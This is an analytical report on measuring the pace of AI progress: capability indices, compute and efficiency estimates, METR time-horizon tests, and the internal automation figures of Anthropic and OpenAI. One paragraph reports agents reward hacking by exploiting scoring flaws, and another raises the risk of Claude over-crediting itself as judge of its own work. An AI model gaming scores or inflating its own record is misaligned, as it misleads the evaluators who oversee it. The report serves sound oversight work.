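Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But when the pace stayed constant, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. An acceleration reported by the index is therefore a good reason to look at other evidence, but the index is too unreliable to trigger strong measures on its own.

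A general index may also miss the abilities that matter most for takeoff. Epoch AI publishes separate versions for mathematics and software engineering, and Anthropic's Claude models have consistently done better in software engineering than their general scores would suggest. The software version is probably more relevant for a dashboard about AI research.

### Why equal steps need not mean equal gains

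Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nothing in the data shows that a rise from 140 to 150 on the index represents the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. Tests of people have the same problem. A pupil who gets six out of ten in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but it would be absurd to conclude that the first pupil is 50% better.

Part of the problem is that the distance between two scores depends on the formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores equally well but give different distances. Lewis considers this a minor issue because it would change small gaps between models but leave the broad trend much the same.

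The choice of benchmarks matters more, because researchers design new tests to tell the current best models apart. If AI progress slowed while new tests became sensitive to smaller differences, modest improvements would produce large jumps in scores, and the index might keep rising steadily. The formula can separate the effect of better models from that of more sensitive tests only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the scores rank the models but don't measure the distances between them.

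Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an apparent acceleration in 2024 in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The arrival of reasoning models is the obvious explanation, but changes in the tests could have distorted all three measures in the same way. Lewis points out that many new benchmarks for maths, coding and reasoning appeared at around the same time, and that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The time horizon series also switches to a different set of tasks at roughly the point where it starts rising faster. The fourth measure, a single benchmark that did not change in this way, showed no acceleration.

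Lewis considers this evidence far from conclusive, and a real acceleration is still plausible. But the three measures all switched to harder reasoning tests, so they are weaker evidence than three independent measures would be.

The choice of scale can also change the apparent shape of progress. Ho and colleagues found that each extra unit of capability on their original scale corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times longer. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, which looks like a straight line when plotted on that scale. Plotted as time horizons, the same progress is an exponential curve, rising about 7.6-fold a year. Neither chart is enough to determine whether AI is improving steadily or explosively.

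A dashboard can avoid much of this difficulty by fixing a score and measuring what it takes to reach it. It could report how many months pass before a cheaper model matches the current leader, or how much compute or money the same score requires a year later. These comparisons use only the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale would not change them. The benchmarks must still be a fair test of the ability being measured.

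### How much less compute the same result needs

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed result, the usual measure of algorithmic efficiency, falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that first took 6 × 10^25 operations would take 10^25 a year later and about 1.7 × 10^24 after two years.

To get this figure, they had to separate better methods from larger training runs, since new models usually have both. They assumed that:

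capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of different sizes in the same way, so the differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 5.9, which rounds to the sixfold figure.

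The estimate is very sensitive to k. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a yearly gain of about 4-fold, while using only Llama 3.1 gives about 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. A dashboard that shows "6× a year" without this range would overstate the estimate's precision.

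The two trends multiply, so if training compute grows fivefold in a year and each operation achieves as much as six did a year earlier, effective compute grows thirtyfold. For example, a company might train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations one year and another with 3 × 10^26 the next. Matching the second model with the first year's methods would have taken 1.8 × 10^27 operations. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for slightly more than half of the growth at these central figures. They would account for about 70% if efficiency improved 50-fold a year, and for none at the bottom of the range.

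Other estimates differ partly because they measure something else. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. Its estimate is 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025, compared with about threefold in an earlier study of the period from 2012 to 2023. A commenter on the post objects that some of the models used as starting points were unusually inefficient. Their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weak methods, so others could easily match them with less. The commenter suggests separate figures for catching up with inefficient and efficient models. The second figure is more useful for tracking takeoff, because the feedback loop depends on improving the best methods rather than copying them.

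The efficiency gain from a new design may also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that saves only about 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If a company tests the design at the larger size, part of the fourfold gain comes from having more compute. Someone who assumes that the company could make equal gains on fixed compute would then overestimate the speed of a takeoff. Davidson expects the error to be small if companies measure their progress every few months, since compute grows little in that time, and asks them to publish the data that would show whether it is. Efficiency figures should therefore always include the size of the run.

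### The price of a fixed level of performance

The price of using a model affects how many AI researchers a company can afford to run. To track this price, analysts choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and compare the prices per token. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes a fall of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks. The yearly declines in the table range from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the chosen score. A service that costs $10 today would cost $1.11 in a year at the slowest rate and about one cent at the fastest. An average would hide these differences, so a dashboard should track prices separately for a few scores relevant to AI research.

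Cheaper chips explain only a little of the fall in price. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so a ninefold fall leaves a factor of about six to be explained by smaller models, better software and lower profit margins. Because margins affect this indicator, a price war can make AI look more efficient when nothing technical has changed.

Cost per completed task is a better measure for a dashboard than price per token, because reasoning models write long chains of working before they answer. If the price per token falls tenfold but the model uses five times as many tokens, the cost of the task only halves.

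### A test against Anthropic's own figures

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a record of the company's models since 2023, giving outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) focuses on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

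According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account from a Chinese technology outlet, the post also said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used far fewer. Kaplan wrote that most recent gains in capability had come from algorithmic progress, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any one run. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind Claude.

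A weakness of the fivefold trend is that it follows the largest training runs rather than the most capable models, because Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the top ten by training compute at release. The largest run in Epoch AI's overview is Grok 4, a 2025 xAI model, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a fifth of that.

A sixfold gain in efficiency over a year would reduce the compute needed to match Grok 4 to about 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below Anthropic's limit. But some of these Claude models performed much better than Grok 4, so either Anthropic's efficiency has improved faster than sixfold a year, or Grok 4 was an inefficient baseline, or both. McCandlish says that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its figures may not apply to the whole industry.

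The direction of the errors matters more than their size. Many of the old estimates may still lie within their stated ranges, since a speculative record allows for a factor of 30. But the errors all point upwards, so they don't cancel out in an average, as random errors partly would. If the overestimates of compute have also grown over time, they would make efficiency gains look too small. In Ho and colleagues' model, a capability gain of 0.55 units a year alongside fivefold growth in compute implies an efficiency gain of about fivefold. If compute had grown only 2.5-fold, the same capability gain would imply an efficiency gain of about elevenfold.

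In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov revises an earlier guess that the first Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov now thinks Anthropic used about half as much chip time as the guess assumed, and a more precise number format in which chips perform about half as many operations per second. Together, these changes would cut the estimate to about a quarter. The format alone accounts for a factor of two, and Epoch AI does not adjust for format when it counts operations. Nesov also stresses that Anthropic's statement covers "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10^26 operations.

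Compute totals for single training runs also leave out a lot of compute that companies use for experiments and for generating artificial training data. Some apparent improvements in methods may come from this additional compute. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Kaplan's figures also show that counting only the models above a fixed threshold can mislead. A dashboard that used the 10^26-operation threshold in California's and New York's AI safety laws would miss most of the 2026 Claude models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers.

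Pretraining loss could fill part of the gap if companies keep publishing it. OpenAI released its curve in November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic released one. Models are not about to hit a ceiling on this measure, and it is available before the later stages of training begin. However, it doesn't capture any of what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's own version of the capability index, against 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored only 137. The two companies measure loss on different text, so a dashboard can track each curve over time but cannot use the curves to rank the companies.

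### What is covered and what is missing

The most important gap is unreleased models. Anthropic's curve shows that by August 2026 the company had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost equal to the 0.237 of Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model in early December. By November, its best internal model had reached 0.225. According to 机器之心, that last improvement is about as large as the one from mid-2024 to mid-2025. A database of released models would not have shown this progress at the time.

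How AI companies divide their compute among different uses is also largely hidden. Epoch AI estimates the total that each leading developer uses, but these totals don't show how much serves customers and how much runs AI agents that do research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, but one snapshot from one company cannot show a trend. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that all AI companies regularly publish such figures and that independent auditors verify them.

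| Coverage | Quantity | What is available |
|---|---|---|
| Well covered | Chip sales and chip performance per dollar | Regular updates from Epoch AI |
| Well covered | Large data centres, including those under construction | Satellite images and building permits |
| Well covered | Prices and benchmark scores of released models | Public price lists and test results |
| Roughly estimated | Training compute of models whose developers keep it secret | Estimates within a factor of 3 to 30, probably too high for Claude |
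| Roughly estimated | Algorithmic efficiency | About 6× a year, with a range of 1× to 50× |
| Roughly estimated | Price of a fixed level of performance | Yearly falls of 9× to 900×, depending on the level |
| Roughly estimated | Total compute used by each leading developer | Estimates with 90% intervals |
| Absent | Abilities of internal models | Occasional releases, such as the loss curves from Anthropic and OpenAI |
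| Absent | Division of compute inside companies | A voluntary snapshot from Anthropic |
| Absent | AI's own contribution to efficiency gains | Studies with inside access, such as METR's at Anthropic |

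## Testing whether AI can do research engineering

A research engineer writes the code for an experiment, runs it and fixes whatever breaks. Unlike compute totals or a general capability index, tests of ability can show whether an AI system can do this job, even before a company puts the system to work. Testers often report the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate.

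### How to measure a time horizon

METR published the method in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with automatic scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that lists its results, describes the procedure:

1. Time skilled people on each task. The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
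2. Run the AI model on the same tasks, six times each. A scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and work in steps, turns it into an agent.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten hours to twenty.
4. Read off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

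Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, α reflects the model's ability, and β describes how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). When p is 80%, the odds of success are four to one and the left side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

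With t in minutes, a hypothetical model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2^6, or 64 minutes, and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The table applies the same curve to four real tasks from the 2025 paper.

| Task | Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 97% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 85% |
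| Write a script that converts data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes | 53% |
| Make a program for testing share trades 30 times faster | 8 hours | 15% |

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% time horizons, the length of tasks they complete with 80% reliability, were about five times shorter than their 50% horizons. The difference matters for research, where one step builds on another. If nobody corrects failures, a five-step project succeeds about a third of the time when each step has an 80% chance of success, but only about 3% of the time when each has a 50% chance.

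A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds, on average, at half of the tasks that take people about two hours. The agent's own working time is usually shorter, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies from task to task, and an average of 50% can include a sizeable group of tasks that the model cannot do at all. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

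### From one hour to a working week

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. The longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the task set, increasing the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time of AI time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Some of this drop came from the change in tasks. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although none of these models had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the new set better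 overall.

| Model | Release or test date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
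| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

When METR added the early Mythos Preview to its page in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

A new task set followed in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of public models on skills relevant to speeding up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the main results as that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra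 can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold in a year. Doubling every 131 days makes that about 7-fold, and doubling every 3.6 months about 10-fold. The original paper extrapolated its trend and projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from a 40-hour week and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach that length in a little over seven months, in 2027.

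Even people who follow these figures closely have underestimated them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast for the record at the end of the year, with a median of about 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half the median within weeks, and a working week is already at the 80th percentile. However, the readings for 2025 and November 2026 come from different task sets, so a dashboard should not attribute the whole rise between them to better models.

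### Why long tasks make estimates noisy and expensive

A test measures a model's horizon best when it has many tasks near that length, including some the model solves and some it fails. As models improve, they solve nearly all the short tasks, so the estimate depends increasingly on the few long ones.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a model solves half of the test's 31 longest tasks and that these are all about the same length. Chance in the choice of tasks would alone leave its true success rate uncertain, anywhere from about 32% to 68%. With β at 0.6, as in the earlier example, the horizon could then be 2.3 times longer or shorter than the estimate. With only ten such tasks, the factor would be about five. Real intervals also narrowed when long tasks were added. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but the upper limit for the stronger Opus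 4.6 was more than five times its estimate.

The human times are uncertain too. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of all tasks without a valid measured time at 29%. Timing people is difficult because many attempts fail. In the 2025 study, professionals made 558 attempts at the tasks outside the very short group, and 286 succeeded.

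*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with these uncertainties included. The intervals became 14% wider, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that lengthens all the task times by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, because those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

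The choice of curve matters more as the test has fewer hard tasks left. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the fitting method that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. Nguyen and Fithian challenge a more basic assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than the standard curves did.

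The best models passed the 30-minute mark long ago, so this flat stretch mainly affects how to interpret past progress. Part of the climb from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have required less improvement than the chart suggests. Nobody knows whether week-long tasks have a similar stretch, because there are so few of them.

More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including task design. METR's original study used 2,529 hours of human attempts for all 170 of its tasks. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, tasks that match the best model's horizon today will be about a tenth as long as the best model's horizon in a year, so the cost will recur.

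### RE-Bench and the tests that followed it

METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, was an early attempt to compare AI agents with human experts at research engineering. It has seven open-ended machine learning environments, each meant to take an expert about eight hours, and METR collected 71 attempts by human experts. Each environment grades solutions by quality rather than as pass or fail. When both had two hours per environment, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

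Those results suggested that agents worked fast but gained little from extra time, whereas people kept improving. Eight-hour tasks no longer limit agents much. The seven environments became part of METR's time horizon tasks, which METR then expanded. Even the expanded set was nearly saturated by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

In June 2026, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of the hardest software tasks available, including some in research and development, to get a quick upper limit on its abilities. The model solved several tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, and the tests could not establish an upper limit. METR judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on the test results, earlier trends and information from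 Anthropic, and said it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident.

A saturated test still gives a lower limit on a model's ability, but a dashboard also needs an upper limit. A test whose longest tasks take a day or two cannot provide the reassurance that a model cannot yet do month-long projects. METR has responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks, and separate tests of judgement.

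### Testing research judgement

A research engineer has to decide what is worth building, which result to believe and when to give up on an idea. Reinforcement learning has improved AI most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Few research decisions can be checked this way, and it may take months to see that a choice of direction was good. Like the training, the tests are biased toward tasks that a program can score, since these are the easiest to run in large numbers.

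Most of Mythos 5's failures in June were of this sort. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to put first.

METR tested judgement more directly in its November update. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the move to more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

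Designing an evaluation is research work, so the first result is good evidence that people are still needed for part of the job. But as long as experts rate every design as useless, the score stays at zero even if the designs are improving, just as a saturated test stays at 100%. Improvement would show up earlier if experts rated AI and human designs together on a scale, without knowing who wrote each one.

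Anthropic has tested a narrower kind of judgement by comparing Claude with the company's researchers on choosing the next step in a project. Claude scored 64% in April 2026. The two results are compatible, because choosing a sensible next step in an existing project is easier than devising a new project. The score also depends on which decisions the test includes. If researchers had made poor choices in many of them, a high score is easier to get. Before adding such a figure, dashboard maintainers should find out how Anthropic chose the decisions, who judged the answers and whether the judges knew which were Claude's.

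Philosophical arguments are further from AI research than either of these tasks. They are useful mainly for checking whether judgement improves in general or only where companies have trained for it.

### Do clean tests exaggerate what AI can do?

The most common criticism of time horizons is that the tasks are too tidy. Each has clear instructions, needs little background knowledge and ends in a result that a program can score. METR largely agrees, and compares the people it timed to new employees or freelancers, who lack the context of someone already on the project. When Kwa and colleagues had METR's contractors fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. A task rated at eight hours might therefore take a well-informed colleague between half an hour and an hour and a half.

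METR defends the trend. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar pace on the more and less messy ones. METR has also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons there can be much longer or shorter. The messiest tasks in the test may still be tidier than ordinary research, so neither finding is conclusive. METR later found that models perform substantially worse when reviewers judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic.

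*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the criticism with figures from inside companies. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons and compared them with the length of tasks the companies' AI completed in real work. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that such charts badly mislead people about both current abilities and the speed of improvement.

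The gap is large, but it has several possible causes. The converted figures are extrapolations, not METR measurements. If OpenAI measures tasks by how long they take staff who know the work well, the difference in speed between contractors and maintainers could alone account for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a gap of roughly two- to sevenfold. The messiness of real tasks probably explains some of the rest. Naam's comparison is a strong reason for a dashboard to show test horizons and real-task completion side by side and never convert one into the other.

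Critics also object that results depend on the set-up. When METR changed the software that runs its tests, GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR replies that these changes lie well within the intervals. Three models that it ran on the new tasks each had almost the same horizon in both systems. But statistical tests confirmed that GPT-4o and o3 did better in the old system, so the set-up can matter for particular models. A weak set-up makes a model look less capable than it is, and in an early-warning system that is more dangerous than making it look more capable.

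Agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, and testers must decide how to score those runs. METR searches for them with AI models, keywords and human readers, and several people review the suspicious ones before deciding whether to change the score. It also checks that the agent had a large enough token budget to finish. Two testers who make these decisions differently could publish different horizons for the same model.

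### Rules for entering a result on a dashboard

A time horizon needs at least five entries. For GPT-5, the first published result would look like this, with the 80% figure as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted it from METR's report:

| Entry | GPT-5, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 95% interval | 1 hour 8 minutes to 4 hours 41 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 25 minutes |
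| Set-up | First task set (170 tasks), METR's own test software |
| Distance from the ceiling | 14 tasks of eight hours or more, all well above the 50% horizon |

The interval belongs on the chart because readers rarely look for it in a note. It mostly describes how much the result might change with different tasks. Two models tested on the same tasks share much of that error, so one can be clearly better than the other even if their intervals overlap.

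The 80% horizon should have its own line because it is the better guide to what a company could delegate without checking every result. It is also about five times shorter, so it reaches the test's ceiling later. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort it.

The set-up entry should list the task set, the scaffold, the token limit and how the testers treated reward hacking. If any of these changes, the dashboard's maintainers should start a new line and rerun a few older models so that readers can see how much the change shifted the scores. Without those reruns, GPT-5's 55% rise in January 2026 would have looked like progress.

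The dashboard can show how close a model is to the test's ceiling by counting the tasks longer than the model's estimated 50% horizon, and how many of those have measured human times. When fewer than about ten tasks are longer, the dashboard should report the horizon as "at least" that length and stop using it to calculate the pace of progress. The exact cut-off is a matter of judgement, but the sampling error at ten tasks is already about fivefold in each direction. Testers should also commission harder tasks when a result reaches the ceiling. They need to do this months before the tasks are needed, because people have to complete them before the results mean anything.

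The dashboard should also label gaps in the record. METR usually takes one to two weeks or more to evaluate a model, and it does not test every important one. In May 2026, METR's page had no result for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A flat line on the chart may only mean that nobody has published a test of the newest model, so each point should be labeled with the test date and whether the model was public or internal.

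## Measuring how much AI research AI itself carries out

Measuring how much research an AI system actually does requires records from inside a company, because tests measure only what the system could do for a research team. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures from such records between September and November 2026. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, and OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks they received in October. These percentages measure different things, so they cannot be used to judge which company has automated more.

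### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in September 2026, together with measures of agent oversight and compute use. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company listed the work that goes into building a model by first sampling about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It then sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, including 378 at the finest level. For example, a broad category for running experiments might contain a narrower one for monitoring training runs, which might contain one for diagnosing hardware faults.

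Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part. A separate Claude model used this information to assign an automation level from AL0 to AL5. Epoch AI devised the scale, which resembles the one for self-driving cars.

| Level | Label | Meaning | Share of work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | No AI | People do everything | Under 10% for AL0 to AL2 together |
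| AL1 and AL2 | AI assists | People do the work with some help | Included above |
| AL3 | AI collaborates | People and AI do the work together | Over 64% |
| AL4 | AI leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction, and people supervise | About 26% |
| AL5 | Fully autonomous | AI works without human involvement | 0% |

In February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of the work Anthropic measured. By August, over 90% of that work was at "AI collaborates" or above, but none was fully autonomous.

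The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters most for takeoff risk. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the concern is that an AI system that leads will make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The 26% is not evidence that Claude already makes such decisions, because a task can reach AL4 when a person decides that a project needs a data filter and asks for a working one, and Claude builds it.

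The AL4 boundary can also make progress look more sudden than it was. A category adds nothing to the 26% until it reaches AL4, and then it counts in full. If many categories were just below AL4 in February, a moderately better model could have raised them all to AL4 at once. A dashboard should show the share at every level, so readers can see work building up below AL4. The task list comes from July, so it may leave out work that staff did in February and have since dropped.

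The result depends heavily on how much each category counts, and IT之家's account includes no weights. Suppose a company does only two kinds of work. In one month it monitors training runs 900 times, at ten minutes each, and designs 50 experiments, at six hours each. AI leads all the monitoring and none of the design. AI's share is 50% if the two categories count equally, 95% if every task counts equally, and 33% if every hour counts equally. A company could choose weights that produce the figure it wants, so it should publish them and keep them fixed.

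### Claude as the judge of its own work

Claude both gathered the evidence for the index and rated it. Using a separate model as the judge helps if the models make different mistakes, but two versions of Claude may well make the same ones. For instance, both might give Claude too much credit or interpret "leads" too generously.

Small errors at the boundary can add up because so much work is at AL3. If Claude really led 20% of the work and collaborated on 70%, a judge that wrongly promoted one in ten of the collaborative tasks would report 27%. A constant error would matter less for the trend. But if Anthropic replaced the judge with a newer Claude model, the index could change even if the work did not. Running the new judge on an old sample would show how much of the change came from the judge.

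The records may overstate AI's share of the work, because agents log every step while a researcher's own thinking leaves almost no trace. A human judge who read only the records would make the same mistake, so a check has to include the people who did the work. Staff could rate a random sample of their own recent tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. With 300 tasks, the sampling error on a figure of 26% would be about five percentage points in either direction, small enough to detect a large bias.

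In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary on a Korean developers' forum, 박정환 (2026) calls for a method that all companies share and a check on the judge by a third party or another company's model, so that outsiders can verify the index. Anthropic plans to host independent evaluators and give them about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. The public may still not see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

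### OpenAI's record of completed tasks

OpenAI looks only at the tasks researchers give to agents. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

An earlier post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes how the company produced similar figures in September. The tasks came from researchers' sessions with coding agents, and the data covered most such use. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and its chart of success over time omitted any point based on fewer than 50 sessions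 or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain cases can change the reported success rate considerably. Suppose researchers give agents 1,000 tasks, the classifier can determine the outcome of 600, and agents completed 276 of those. The reported success rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 28%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 68%, if they all succeeded. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably easier to specify and check, which would make the reported rate too high. A dashboard should show the share of uncertain cases next to the success rate.

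The September figures include some successes in which a person stepped in. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one intervention. The November figure of 46% includes only tasks that agents completed unaided, which is a stricter standard, so plotting the two posts' success rates on one line would mix different measures.

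The average success rate can also rise because researchers give agents a different mix of work. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks throughout the year. If monitoring grows from 30% to 60% of the tasks they receive, the average rises from 41% to 57% without any improvement in ability. OpenAI found that monitoring was one of the uses that grew most between January and August. The average can also fall if researchers come to trust their agents more and give them harder tasks. Reporting each kind of work separately avoids both problems.

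The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) correctly describes the 46% as a share of delegated tasks. AI's share of all the work also depends on how much researchers delegate. If they delegate half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, a 46% success rate means that agents complete 23% of all such tasks. If they delegate 80%, agents complete 37% at the same success rate.

### Why 26% and 46% cannot be compared

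| | Anthropic's 26% | OpenAI's 46% |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | AI research and development across the company | Two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave to agents |
| What counts | Work that AI leads while people supervise | Tasks that agents complete without help |
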